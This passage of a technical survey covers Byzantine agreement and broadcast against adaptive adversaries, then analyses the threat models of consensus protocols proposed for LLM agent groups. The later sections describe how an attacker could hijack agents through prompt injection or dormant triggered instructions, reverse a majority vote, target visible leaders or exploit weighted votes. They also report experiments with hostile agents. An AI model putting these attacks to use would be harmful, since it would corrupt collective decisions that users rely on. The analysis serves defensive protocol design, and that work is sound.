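| Static adversary, protocol from 2006 | log *n* | log *n* |
| Adaptive adversary, lower bound from 1998 | *t*/√(*n* log *n*) | √(*n*/log *n*) |
| Adaptive adversary, lower bound from 2026 | *t*²/(*n* log *n*) | *n*/log *n* |
| Adaptive adversary, protocol from 2025 | the smaller of *t*² log *n*/*n* and *t*/log *n* | *n*/log *n* |

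The 2025 protocol is by Dufoulon and Pandurangan, and the newest lower bound comes from Efron (2026), in *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary*. Together they nearly settle how many rounds agreement needs under adaptive corruption. If the adversary can corrupt a fixed share of the parties, doubling the size of the group adds a constant number of rounds under static corruption but almost doubles the number of rounds under adaptive corruption. If the adversary can corrupt only √*n* parties, the 2025 protocol needs order log *n* rounds, so a few adaptive corruptions add little to the round count.

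The protocol works in phases. In each phase the parties vote twice, and a party that receives enough votes for the same value keeps it. The vote thresholds ensure that all honest parties that keep a value keep the same one. The others adopt the result of a common coin, a random bit that is supposed to be the same for all parties. If the coin matches the value that some parties kept, all honest parties agree, and the protocol soon ends. The adversary can influence which value the parties keep, but only before it sees the tosses that determine the coin.

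To produce the coin, every party picks +1 or −1 at random and sends it to everyone. Each party adds up the numbers it receives and sets the coin by whether the sum is negative. With 10,000 parties, the sum is typically about 100 away from zero. If the adversary corrupts a party that picked +1 and makes it send −1, the sum changes by 2, so 50 corruptions can change it by at most 100. In about 31% of runs, the sum is more than 100 away from zero, so the adversary can't change the coin for anyone, even though it sees all the picks before choosing which parties to corrupt. In general, Dufoulon and Pandurangan show that the coin works with constant probability if the adversary corrupts at most ½√*n* of the parties that toss it.

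For larger budgets, the protocol divides the parties into *c* committees of *n*/*c* members each, and a different committee tosses the coin in each phase. Everyone knows the committees from the start. This is safe because a committee supplies only the coin and does not decide the outcome. Each party belongs to one committee, so corrupting it helps spoil only that committee's coin. Spoiling the coin of a committee with *s* members takes roughly √*s* corruptions, so spoiling all *c* coins takes about *c* × √(*n*/*c*) = √(*cn*). This exceeds *t* once *c* is larger than about *t*²/*n*. The extra factor of log *n* in the table makes it very unlikely that every coin fails. For budgets close to *n*/3, the protocol instead uses about *t*/log *n* small committees.

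Efron's lower bound relies on a similar square root, which here helps the adversary. Once all the coin tosses are fixed, the protocol is deterministic, and by an older argument the adversary can keep it undecided for *R* rounds, on some input, by crashing at most one party per round. There are only about *n*^(*cR*) possible crash schedules, for some constant *c*, so at least one of them must delay a randomised run with probability at least about 1/*n*^(*cR*).

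That probability is tiny, but an adaptive adversary can raise it by watching the tosses and replacing messages that would end the delay. Efron proves that the adversary can force any event of probability *p* by corrupting about √(*n* log(1/*p*)) parties on average. Forcing the delay takes about √(*nR* log *n*) corruptions, which is within the limit of *t* as long as *R* is below about *t*²/(*n* log *n*). In the 1998 proof, the adversary had to corrupt about √(*n* log *n*) more parties in every round, so it reached the limit sooner.

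The adversary needs its full view of the system to do this. Efron notes that even under adaptive corruption, agreement takes a constant or nearly constant expected number of rounds if the parties have private channels, or if the adversary has limited computing power and can't see the parties' internal states. An attacker who reads a group's messages but not its members' memories is weaker than the full-information adversary, so the lower bounds do not automatically apply.

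An adversary is also much weaker when its information is slightly out of date. *Breaking the $\tilde\Omega(\sqrt{n})$ Barrier* (Robinson, Scheideler and Setzer, 2018) studies an adversary that knows the full state of the network at the beginning of the previous round but not what has happened since. It can block all communication of a constant fraction of the parties in each round, though it can't make them lie. The paper's algorithms still finish in order log *n* rounds. For an attacker on a group of agents, how quickly they can act on a message could therefore matter as much as whether they can read it.

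### Secret self-selection and replacement of speakers

*Algorand* (2016), a cryptocurrency design, uses small committees but hides their members until they send a message. To find out privately whether it belongs to the committee, each party uses its secret key to apply a verifiable random function to the round number. The function returns a random-looking number and a proof that anyone can check with the party's public key. If the number is below a published limit, the party is on the committee and attaches the proof to its message.

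If each party speaks only when its random number falls below a limit, and 9% of numbers do, about nine of 100 parties speak in each round. Until they speak, the adversary has to choose which parties to corrupt without knowing who is on the committee, so its chance of controlling the committee is about the same as under static corruption.

A committee member reveals itself when it sends a message, so the protocol must not rely on that member again. *Algorand* calls a protocol "player-replaceable" if it still works when new parties take over at each step. Corrupting members who have already sent their messages then gives the adversary no control over the next committee.

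*YOSO* ("you only speak once"), by Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, applies this idea to secure computation. Its protocols consist of roles that each send one message and keep no memory afterwards. *YOSO* leaves open how to assign these roles to machines, which is itself a difficult problem. New speakers in an agreement protocol can continue from the public messages, but in a secure computation they must receive secrets from their predecessors before anyone knows who they are.

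*Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* points out that an attacker who watches the network might target the recipients of messages as well as the senders. YOSO protocols therefore use channels that hide a message's recipient. In *Nested YOSO MPC*, Abraham, Chouatt and colleagues (2025) say that existing ways of assigning roles have significant limitations, including the large amount of data parties must broadcast.

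### Stopping a speaker from voting twice

Secret self-selection still allows an attack within a single round. When a party votes for 0 and proves that it is eligible, the adversary can corrupt it at once and make it vote for 1 in the same round with the same proof. If the adversary does this to the whole committee, both 0 and 1 get enough votes, and honest parties may output different values.

*Algorand* prevents this by erasing keys. Each party signs its vote with a key that it uses once and then destroys, so an adversary who corrupts the party afterwards can't sign a second vote. *Another Look at ALGORAND* (2019) calls erasure unrealistic, because users have no incentive to destroy their keys and might even sell them to the adversary. The objection is strongest for a network run by strangers. A company that runs all the agents in a group could make sure signing keys are deleted, since ordinary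 software can handle them outside the transcript that the language model reads.

Chan and colleagues avoid erasure by tying eligibility to the bit being voted for. A party applies the verifiable random function to both the round number and that bit, so its eligibility to vote for 0 has no bearing on its eligibility to vote for 1. Corrupting a party that has just voted for 0 is therefore no more likely to gain the adversary a vote for 1 than corrupting any other party.

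The proof counts attempts to vote. Let *λ* be the expected number of voters when every party tries once, and suppose a value needs 2*λ*/3 votes to pass. An honest party tries to vote for only one value per round, while a corrupted party can try for both, so there are at most *n* + *t* attempts. Each succeeds with probability *λ*/*n*. If *t* is below *n*/3, the expected number of successes is less than 4*λ*/3, but both values can pass only if at least 4*λ*/3 attempts succeed. If *t* stays below *n*/3 by a fixed margin, the probability that both pass shrinks exponentially as *λ* grows.

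The committees need to be large for this to work well. With 10,000 parties, 2,000 of them corrupted, and *λ* = 900, at most 1,080 successes are expected, and the required 1,200 are reached about once in 10,000 rounds. With *λ* = 90, the same calculation only guarantees a probability below about 13%. Chan and colleagues recommend that everyone vote if the group has no more than *λ* members. A group of ten agents therefore has little reason to use secret committees, since all ten can easily vote.

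Value-specific eligibility works best when there are only two values. Dryja and colleagues describe an attack called vote grinding, in which the adversary tries many proposals until it finds one for which unusually many corrupted parties are eligible to vote. In a cryptocurrency, it can generate these proposals by making up transactions. Agents that vote on free text would probably have the same problem, because an attacker could keep rewording an answer.

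Dryja and colleagues instead make extra votes slow to produce. Their protocol uses a verifiable delay function, a computation that takes many sequential steps, even on parallel hardware, but whose result is quick to check. The adversary must complete such a computation before sending further messages from a party it has just corrupted.

Separate committees for 0 and 1 can help even if most parties are corrupted. *Sublinear-Round Byzantine Agreement under Corrupt Majority*, by Chan, Pass and Shi, uses them in a broadcast protocol that needs only one honest committee member.

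These methods also require every party to know the others' public keys before the run. Chan and colleagues prove that without registered keys, a broadcast protocol in which only a few parties speak fails if the adversary can corrupt about as many parties as speak, even if 99% of all parties stay honest and reliably erase their secrets.

In their attack, the adversary simulates a second copy of the group where the sender has the opposite input. Whenever a simulated party would speak, the adversary corrupts the real party with the same name and makes it send the simulated message. An honest listener receives two consistent sets of messages and can't tell which one is real. Since few parties speak, the attack takes few corruptions. If the listener knows everyone's public keys, the adversary can't imitate a party whose secret key it doesn't have.

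### Electing random numbers instead of parties

King and Saia (2010), in *Breaking the O(n^2) Bit Barrier*, found a way to hold elections without giving power to the winners. In an earlier protocol, groups of parties elected some of their members to the next level, until a small representative group remained. This works against a static adversary, but an adaptive one can wait until that last group is elected and then corrupt everyone in it.

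In King and Saia's protocol, the candidates are lists of random numbers. Each party creates a list at the start and splits it into shares, which it gives to a small group. When a list wins an election, the parties who hold its shares split them into further shares, send these to a larger group and erase their own. With each win, the adversary has to corrupt more parties to read or destroy the list. Corrupting the party that created the list is no longer enough, because that party has already passed on the shares. The parties reconstruct the numbers only when they need them to run the elections or toss the common coins for the final agreement.

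The protocol withstands adaptive corruption of any fixed share of the parties below one third. The number of rounds grows as a power of log *n*, and each party sends about √*n* bits, up to logarithmic factors. The protocol relies on private channels and erasure, so it does not contradict the lower bounds for an adversary that sees everything.

### What fails if the adversary can delete sent messages

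King and Saia's protocol and the protocols with secret committees assume that a message from an honest party still arrives if the adversary corrupts the sender a moment later. The adversary can then send additional messages in that party's name.

Without this assumption, secret self-selection no longer protects a small committee. The adversary waits until the members speak, then corrupts them and deletes their messages before delivery. If it can corrupt 2,000 participants and 45 speak per round, it can silence every speaker for 44 rounds in a row.

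Chan and colleagues show that if the adversary can delete messages that have just been sent, any broadcast protocol that works with sufficiently high probability needs an expected number of messages of at least order *t*², even if the parties use randomness and have registered keys.

In the proof, the adversary tries to isolate one honest party. Suppose it can corrupt up to 20 parties, and a group of ten parties receives fewer than 100 messages in total from outside the group. At least one of the ten then receives fewer than ten of these messages. The adversary picks one of the ten at random, hoping to find such a party, and corrupts the other nine. Whenever someone outside the group sends the chosen party a message, the adversary corrupts the sender and deletes the message. Doing this ten times brings the total to 19 corruptions, which is within the limit of 20.

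The chosen party hears nothing and has to guess the sender's bit. The parties outside the group can't tell that anything is wrong, because they would see the same messages if the chosen party were corrupted and pretended not to have heard from them. So they output the sender's bit, and the chosen party may output the other one. The full proof uses smaller constants to allow for chance.

Deterministic protocols still work against this adversary, because a party corrupted from the start could also have withheld its message. Dufoulon and Pandurangan's protocol also works, because the adversary it assumes can already replace a party's messages after seeing its coin tosses. In both cases, this protection requires many more messages.

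Prompt injection alone does not usually let an attacker take back a message an agent has already sent, but it might if the agents communicate through a shared document they can all edit.

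## Proofs in broadcast: corrupting a sender after reading its message

Most broadcast protocols begin with the sender passing its message to the other parties, who then check that they all received the same one. An adversary that already controls one of those parties can read the message at this first step and then decide whether to corrupt the sender. Hirt and Zikas, in *Adaptively Secure Broadcast* (2010), showed that this gives an adaptive adversary an influence that no static adversary has, even in protocols that meet all the usual conditions for broadcast.

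Broadcast can be compared to a megaphone. An attacker can listen to the speaker, or take the megaphone before she speaks and make its own announcement. It can't hear her announcement first and then change what everyone else hears, but most broadcast protocols allow an attacker to do that.

### The attack on the Dolev-Strong protocol

Dolev and Strong's 1983 protocol uses signatures and works for any number of corrupted parties. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, describes it roughly as follows:

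1. In round 1, the sender signs its value and sends it to everyone.
2. At the end of round *k*, a party accepts a value only if it carries the signatures of *k* different parties, including the sender's.
3. A party that has accepted a new value adds its own signature and sends the value to everyone in the next round. It does this for at most two values.
4. After *t* + 1 rounds, a party that has accepted exactly one value outputs it. A party that has accepted none, or more than one, outputs a default value.

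Requiring more signatures each round prevents a corrupted sender from showing a value to only some parties at the last moment. A value that arrives in the final round needs *t* + 1 signatures, so at least one honest party has already signed it and sent it to everyone.

Suppose a sender S broadcasts a 1, and the attacker, who prefers a 0, controls a party P. If P's copy arrives first, the attacker reads it, corrupts S, deletes the copies still on their way and sends everyone a signed 0 instead. The honest parties see only the 0 and output it. If S had sent a 0, the attacker would not have corrupted S.

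If all the copies arrive before the attacker can act, the attacker can no longer replace the message, but it can still send a conflicting one. It corrupts S, uses S's key to sign a 0, adds P's signature and sends the result to everyone in round 2. Every honest party has now accepted both values, so they all output the default.

The attacker can wait until round *t* to do this if it has enough corrupted parties to supply the signatures. If it can corrupt three parties and each round lasts one minute, it has about two minutes after round 1 to take over S.

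Agreement and validity hold in both cases, since validity only protects the value of a sender who stays honest, and S did not.

### Corruption fairness

Cohen, Garay and Zikas (2023) express the missing condition as a game in *Completeness Theorems for Adaptively Secure Broadcast*. The sender broadcasts a random bit. The adversary wins if the bit is 0 and the sender stays honest, or if the bit is 1 and the honest parties output 0. A protocol has corruption fairness if no efficient adversary can win with probability noticeably above one half.

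An adversary can win half the time against any protocol by never corrupting anyone, or by corrupting the sender at the start and broadcasting a 0. An adversary that can replace messages wins every time against Dolev-Strong by corrupting the sender only when the secret bit is 1, as in the two-bit protocol.

The effect is easy to measure when a large number *n* of parties each broadcast a random bit and the adversary wants as many ones as possible. A static adversary chooses *t* parties to corrupt before seeing their bits, and on average half of them would have broadcast a 1 anyway, so the expected number of ones is (*n* + *t*)/2. An adaptive adversary corrupts only parties that are broadcasting a 0, which raises the expected number to *n*/2 + *t*. With 100 parties and 20 corruptions, the static adversary gets 60 ones on average and the adaptive one gets 70. If the protocol had corruption fairness,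 the adaptive adversary would also get only 60.

Hirt and Zikas give a smaller example in which ten parties announce random bits in turn, and an adversary who can corrupt up to three of them wants all ten bits to be 1. With a megaphone, at least seven honest bits must come up 1 by chance, which has a probability of at most 1/128, or about 0.8%. With an ordinary broadcast protocol, the adversary's chance of success rises to 46/512, or about 9%.

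This figure applies to an adversary that corrupts one party at the start to hear the others, has it announce a 1, and then succeeds only if there are at most two zeros among the other nine. An attacker who can read the messages without controlling a party in the group could use all three corruptions on zeros and would succeed in about 17% of runs.

Another of their examples concerns someone who must prove to a group of verifiers that he knows a secret number. Each verifier broadcasts a random challenge, 0 or 1. A cheat can prepare for only one of the two possible challenges from each verifier. Suppose there are 40 verifiers and he can corrupt 20. With a megaphone, he succeeds only if the 20 honest verifiers all happen to send the challenge he prepared for, a chance of about one in a million. With ordinary broadcast, he can read the challenges first and corrupt only the verifiers whose challenges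 he can't answer. There are no more than 20 of these in slightly more than half of all runs, and in those runs he succeeds.

### A vote among ten agents

The same kind of attack can reverse a majority vote. Suppose ten agents discuss a question and then cast a final vote. The discussion shows that seven favour the right answer and three the wrong one. An attacker can corrupt three agents before the vote and make them vote for the wrong answer. If it picks its victims by lot before the discussion, the result depends on how many of them come from the majority:

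| Victims from the majority | Probability | Final vote, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 7 to 3 |
| 1 | 17.5% | 6 to 4 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 5 to 5 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 4 to 6 |

The wrong answer therefore wins 29% of the time, but it wins every time if the attacker reads the discussion first and then picks three agents from the majority.

A static attacker could do as well as an adaptive one if it knew beforehand which agents would find the right answer, perhaps because those agents run a stronger model. But if every set of seven agents is equally likely to form the majority, the attacker has the same 29% chance whichever three victims it picks.

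Three corrupted agents out of ten is within the limit of *t* < *n*/3, so a protocol proven secure up to that limit keeps its proven guarantees. If the agents broadcast their votes, every honest agent receives the same ten votes, with those of the honest agents unchanged, and counts six to four for the wrong answer. If they run a Byzantine agreement protocol instead, validity doesn't apply, because the seven honest agents are split four to three.

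Neither condition requires the group to adopt the answer that most agents held before the attack. The equivalence of static and adaptive corruption for deterministic agreement protocols covers only these conditions, so it doesn't guarantee that outcome either.

The right answer is safe if and only if it leads by more than 2*t* votes, because each changed vote reduces the lead by two. With ten agents and three corruptions, it needs a vote of at least nine to one.

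The attacker in this example reads what an agent says in the discussion and then changes how that agent votes. It does not need to interfere with a message in transit. A secret ballot would not help, because the discussion has already revealed the agents' positions. The agents would have to submit sealed answers before the discussion, and the group would have to count those answers.

### The dispute over mid-round corruption

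Replacing a message that is already on its way requires more speed. In *Adaptively Secure Broadcast, Revisited* (2011), Garay, Katz and colleagues called Hirt and Zikas's model "unrealistically pessimistic". In that model, the attacker has to receive a message, decide whether to corrupt the sender, take control of it and send different messages to the remaining parties, all within one round. They argued that this would take an exceedingly fast attacker or an extremely slow network.

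They assume atomic sending instead, so the adversary cannot corrupt a sender after it sends a message but before everyone receives it. The adversary may still be rushing, so it can read the honest parties' messages in a round before sending its own. Under this assumption, they prove that broadcast as good as a megaphone is possible for any number of corrupted parties. This requires a new protocol, because the attacker can still spoil a message in Dolev-Strong even with atomic sending.

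Hirt and Zikas had already considered this assumption and found it quite strong. They argue that a sender who can reach everyone in one indivisible step has something closer to a broadcast channel than to a network of separate links.

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a round lasts 60 seconds, because the network guarantees delivery only within that time, and corrupting a party takes 30 seconds. An attacker who controls the sender's router can hold back its outgoing messages, read them, corrupt the sender and drop them, without breaking the 60-second guarantee. Cohen and colleagues regard atomic sending, which many recent protocols assume, as a limit on how fast the attacker can corrupt parties, but they don't reject it. Wan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Constant Round Byzantine Broadcast under Dishonest Majority*, rely on atomic sending for a result that settled a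 long-standing question about the speed of broadcast.

### How slow the attacker must be

Matt, Nielsen and Thomsen, in *Formalizing Delayed Adaptive Corruptions and the Security of Flooding Networks*, reduce the disagreement to a comparison of two times. Let *δ* be the time between the attacker's decision to corrupt a party and gaining control of it. Let *σ* be how long a sender must stay honest after it starts sending to guarantee delivery. Atomic sending corresponds to *σ* = 0. If *δ* is greater than *σ*, an attacker who reads a message before deciding to corrupt its sender is too late to stop that message.

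In the example with the router, *δ* is 30 seconds and *σ* can be up to 60 seconds, so the attack works. If the router always forwarded messages within five seconds, the same attacker would fail, even though a round still lasted a minute.

Security requires corruption to be slower still when parties relay messages for one another, as in cryptocurrency networks. The attacker can then cut off a sender by corrupting all its neighbours before they forward the message, even if every link has atomic sending. Matt and colleagues prove that such a network is secure if *δ* is at least *σ* + Δ, where Δ is the longest delivery time over one link, provided each party forwards messages to enough randomly chosen others. If *σ* is five seconds and Δ is 20, a corruption must take at least 25 seconds for the proof to apply.

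The time *δ* starts when the attacker begins working on a particular party, which may be long before the attacker reads anything. An attacker could prepare several break-ins and complete only the one it needs. Matt and colleagues therefore stop counting a party as honest once an attack on it has begun. Instructions that sit in an agent's memory until something triggers them would probably count as preparation, so each agent that carries them should count towards *t*. How fast attackers can hijack an agent from scratch is an empirical question.

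### Commit-then-reveal

Garay and colleagues avoid the attack by keeping the message secret until the parties have agreed on it. The sender first broadcasts a sealed version, using a protocol such as Dolev-Strong. Once everyone has the same sealed version, the sender sends everyone the message and the information that opens the seal. Each party then broadcasts what it received, in case a corrupted sender sent it to only some of them, and everyone uses the first opening that matches the sealed version.

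While the parties are agreeing on the sealed message, the attacker can corrupt the sender and replace or spoil the sealed version, but must decide whether to do so without knowing the contents. Atomic sending ensures that by the time the attacker reads the message, every honest party has also received the opening. Corrupting the sender then is useless, because a seal made by an honest sender opens to only one message.

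Without atomic sending, the attacker can read the opening, corrupt the sender and stop the other copies from being delivered. The honest parties then can't open the seal, so they output the default value. This is less harmful than replacing the message. If a vote stands at seven to three for the right answer, suppressing three of the seven votes still leaves the right answer ahead by four to three, while changing them makes it lose by six to four.

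### Sharing the message, and the limit of one half

Hirt and Zikas's own solution works without atomic sending because the sender does not have to open anything. The sender splits the message into shares and sends one to each party over a private channel, and the parties later combine the shares. The sender can't stop them from recovering the message, even if the attacker corrupts the sender after the shares have been sent.

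This works only if *t* is at most *n*/2. Let *k* be the number of shares needed to recover the message. An attacker that saves one corruption for the sender can corrupt *t* − 1 other parties, so *k* must be at least *t* to keep the message secret. Up to *t* parties may later refuse to give up their shares, so *k* can be at most *n* − *t*. Both conditions can hold only if *t* is at most *n* − *t*, which is the same as *t* being at most *n*/2. With ten parties, *k* = 5 works for five corruptions, but no value of *k* works for six.

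No other method gets past this limit in the same setting. Suppose there are nine parties and an attacker who can corrupt five. The eight parties other than the sender form two groups of four, and one of these groups is the first that could work out the message from what its members have received. The attacker corrupts that group at the start and waits until it can work out the message. If the attacker likes the message, it does nothing. Otherwise it also corrupts the sender and silences all five before they send their messages for that round. The other four can't reliably work out the message from what they have, so they often output something else.

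This attack only requires corrupted parties to go silent, and Cohen and colleagues show that trusted preparation and secure erasure do not prevent it. Some researchers had thought that the limit resulted from the strictness of the simulation test. Cohen and colleagues prove that corruption fairness alone is also impossible beyond *n*/2 for a class of protocols that includes all published ones. The resulting thresholds are:

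| Setting | Agreement and validity | Broadcast as good as a megaphone |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels, no signatures | *t* < *n*/3 | *t* < *n*/3 |
| Signatures, mid-round corruption possible | *t* < *n* | *t* ≤ *n*/2 |
| Signatures and atomic sending | *t* < *n* | *t* < *n* |

Most groups that hope to keep an honest majority can therefore have fair broadcast even against mid-round corruption, but only if they use a protocol designed for it. That requirement is a bigger obstacle for them than the limit of one half.

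### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only through a long sequential computation that extra computers don't speed up much. Cohen and colleagues have the sender put its message in a puzzle and broadcast the puzzle with Dolev-Strong. Everyone then solves it. If the attacker can't solve the puzzle before the broadcast ends, it has to decide whether to corrupt the sender without knowing the message. The sender doesn't need to send an opening, as it would in commit-then-reveal, so the attacker has nothing to intercept. This gives corruption fairness for any number of corrupted parties, even without atomic sending.

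To pass the simulation test, the protocol also needs a random oracle, an idealised hash function that the simulator can adjust. Without it, puzzles have the same commitment problem as sealed inputs. Cohen and colleagues prove that neither the puzzle nor the random oracle is enough by itself.

The puzzle's difficulty depends on a guess about the attacker's hardware. If the broadcast takes four minutes and the attacker can compute ten times as fast as the honest parties, the honest parties will need more than 40 minutes to open the message. The limit on computing speed must also cover the honest parties while the broadcast is running, or an attacker could get one of them to solve the puzzle. This could be a problem for agents that run code on request.

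The work of solving puzzles also grows with the number of parties who send them. In *Transparent Batchable Time-lock Puzzles and Applications to Byzantine Consensus*, Srinivasan, Loss and colleagues constructed puzzles that a party can solve together with about as much work as solving one, without a trusted setup or a fixed limit on the number of puzzles. With these, they can convert a broadcast protocol that needs atomic sending into one that doesn't, in the same number of rounds. They say the construction is far from practically efficient and offer it as evidence that such puzzles are possible.

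*Universally Composable Simultaneous Broadcast against a Dishonest Majority and Applications* (Arapinis, Kocsis and colleagues, 2023) uses a related form of time-lock encryption to keep everyone's messages secret until a common deadline. One application is an election in which the voters count the votes themselves and nobody sees partial results before voting closes. Even an attacker that can corrupt parties mid-round can't pick its victims by how they voted, unless it has learned their positions some other way.

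### Dummy messages

Hiding the content of messages is not enough when only a few parties speak, because the attacker can corrupt whoever sends something. Cohen and colleagues suggest that every party broadcast in every round. Parties with something to say put a 1 in front of their message, and the others send only zeros, which everyone later discards. The broadcast must have corruption fairness, so that the attacker can't tell real messages from dummies until it is too late to act on it.

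This restores some of the protection that secret self-selection loses when an attacker can delete messages. In the earlier example with 45 speakers among 10,000 parties, an attacker that can corrupt 2,000 parties would silence about nine speakers on average instead of all 45, even if it corrupted all 2,000 in that round. But all 10,000 parties now have to broadcast, which removes most of the saving small committees are meant to provide.

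### Messages that need no protection

An ordinary broadcast protocol is good enough when the attacker already knows the message, because reading it early gives the attacker nothing new. Hirt and Zikas prove that a larger protocol can safely use ordinary broadcast if the attacker already knows the content of every message broadcast. The sharing step in the BGW protocol meets this condition, since its parties broadcast only complaints, accusations and replies that the attacker could work out anyway.

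Garay and colleagues find that the 2002 protocol by Canetti, Lindell, Ostrovsky and Sahai also remains secure with ordinary broadcast. Its parties broadcast only sealed values until the last round, when they reveal the output. An attacker can block the output in that round, but the usual definition of secure computation with a corrupt majority allows this.

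## Threat models of the agreement protocols proposed for language-model agents

Agreement proofs assume that honest parties follow the protocol exactly. Ordinary software can do that, but a language model given the rules in a prompt may not. The designs proposed for groups of agents differ in how much of the agreement they leave to the models and in which agents are worth corrupting. Their threat models give little detail about when the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt.

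### Models that carry out the agreement themselves

*Can AI Agents Agree?* relied entirely on the models to reach agreement. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and none had any reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent broadcast a number with a short justification, read a summary of the other agents' messages, and voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid if all honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

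In 600 runs without attackers, the groups reached valid agreement 41.6% of the time. The success rate was 67.4% for groups running Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for those running the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that hostile agents might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

When one attacker joined eight honest agents, the success rate fell sharply, and most of the failed runs never finished. The set-up partly explains this. The attackers were told that a missed deadline counted as a win, so they had little reason to push the group towards an invalid number. The stopping rule also counted the attackers' votes. With one attacker, six of the eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round, and with four attackers, all eight had to.

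The attackers were weaker than Byzantine parties in one respect, since they had to send everyone the same message. The experimenters also fixed who was hostile before each run. All the honest agents ran the same model and had the same role, so the experiment can't show whether an attacker would gain by choosing which agents to compromise.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used ordinary code for one step of a similar game. Before each of 15 honest agents saw the other agents' numbers, a filter removed the lowest and the highest ones, as many from each end as there were attackers. In one set of ten-run tests, groups with the filter agreed in every run, while groups without it agreed in 10% of runs with two attackers and 30% with four.

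The attackers didn't know about the filter and pushed towards extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler attacker could stay within the range of honest values. The classical theorem behind the filter assumes a fixed formula for computing the next number, but here the model still chose that number, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the success seen in the tests.

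In a cleaner design, the models produce answers and code does everything after that. A proof can then guarantee that all honest parties finish with the same output, but not that the models' answers were good.

### What the main proposals assume

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, a protocol with no leader. Worker agents answer a question independently, and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. For each answer, code then computes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

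Jo and Park designed their protocol as an alternative to two protocols with leaders, BlockAgents and Trusted MultiLLMN. In BlockAgents, as they describe it, the first evaluator to broadcast a valid block of assessments becomes the leader, and the other evaluators debate and vote on its proposal. In Trusted MultiLLMN, which Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) present in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, the model that receives the user's request leads. The other models vote on its answer, and their votes are weighted by their past quality and trustworthiness.

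Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), the protocol in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, has each agent score its neighbours' answers itself. The agent ignores up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) proposes H-CSC, a protocol in which agents judge a claim, for example as supported or refuted. Code issues a signed certificate if at least 2*t* + 1 agents give the same verdict.

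*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agreement protocol called Aegean. A leader runs rounds in which agents read each other's reasoning and revise their answers, until enough of them agree.

| Protocol | Whom the attacker may corrupt | When it picks victims | Visible targets | What the designers prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecentLLMs | A minority of workers and a minority of evaluators | Not stated | Fixed roles with equal votes | Nothing, tests only |
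| BlockAgents, as Jo and Park describe it | Leaders and other agents | Not stated | The leader, once it broadcasts its block | No proof mentioned |
| Trusted MultiLLMN | Up to *t* of 3*t* + 1 models | Not stated | The leader, and models likely to have high weights | Consistency and progress, if all votes weigh the same |
| SAC | Up to *F* neighbours of any reliable agent | Not stated | Positions in a fixed network | Limits on what passes the filter, and that filtering doesn't split the network |
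| H-CSC | Up to *t* of at least 3*t* + 1 agents | Not stated | No leader, but a public tie-break order | Consistent certificates, and the honest agents' verdict only if it leads by more than *t* |
| Aegean | Nobody, but up to *t* agents may stop responding | Not stated | The leader | Progress and answer quality, under assumptions about the models |

Xu and colleagues test a "static" attacker, which writes its messages without seeing the honest agents' messages, and a "rushing" attacker, which reads them first. Neither term refers to how the attacker chooses which agents to compromise, and the same agents are hostile throughout in both cases.

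The proofs for Aegean assume that failed agents never send anything false, and that an agent that reads the others' answers can match the best of them. Ruan and colleagues tested the second assumption on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Llama 3.1-8B improved from 43% to 79% after reading other agents' answers, but DeepSeek-R1 changed only one answer in 100 and ended at 63%. This suggests that the assumption doesn't always hold, even without an attacker.

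### Leaders: delay and weaker answers

Jo and Park argue that leaders invite targeted attacks. In their simulation, the time to reach a decision rose almost linearly with the number of corrupted leaders in both leader-based designs, while DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were corrupted. The simulation assumed the corrupted leaders led one after another, which an attacker could arrange by waiting to see who leads.

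Suppose BlockAgents has ten evaluators, of which the attacker can corrupt three, and each evaluator leads at most once, for up to three rounds of debate, as in the simulation. If the order of leaders is random, an attacker that chooses its victims beforehand wastes about 1.1 rounds on average before the first honest leader, while one that corrupts each new leader when it appears wastes nine.

In Trusted MultiLLMN, the attacker may not need to wait to learn the leader. If an application sends all its requests to the same model, the attacker knows the leader before the run. If the attacker can submit requests, it can choose the leader for those requests.

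A corrupted leader can also get a weak answer accepted. In Trusted MultiLLMN, each of the other models supports the leader's answer unless it considers its own better, so the leader can win with a mediocre answer if enough voters have worse ones. Jo and Park estimated the effect on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by assuming that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still win. Accuracy was 64% when the leader needed two-thirds of the votes and 50% when it needed a simple majority, compared with 71% for DecentLLMs. Their assumption fits a hostile leader better than an honest one, so these figures probably overstate how much having a leader lowers accuracy when nobody attacks.

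### Unequal votes: a few agents can outweigh the rest

Luo and colleagues had 15 volunteers rate ten models and turned the ratings into quality weights. Qwen 2.5 received 20.6% of the total weight, GPT-4o 17.5%, Kimi 14.7% and Hunyuan-Large 12.4%. The other six received between 2.7% and 8.8% each. Their design combines these weights with trust scores, but this analysis assumes that quality alone determines the votes.

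An answer needs more than two-thirds of the total weight, so any agents that together hold a third can block every answer. Qwen and GPT-4o together hold 38.1%, which is enough to do this. The proof of progress still allows three corrupted models out of ten, because it counts each vote as one-tenth of the total.

The same two models can get conflicting answers approved. If one of them leads, it can send one answer to some of the other models and another to the rest, and the two corrupted models can vote for both. Each answer then needs a further 28.6% of the vote from the eight honest models, which hold 61.9%. Both answers pass if the honest votes split so that each gets the 28.6% it needs.

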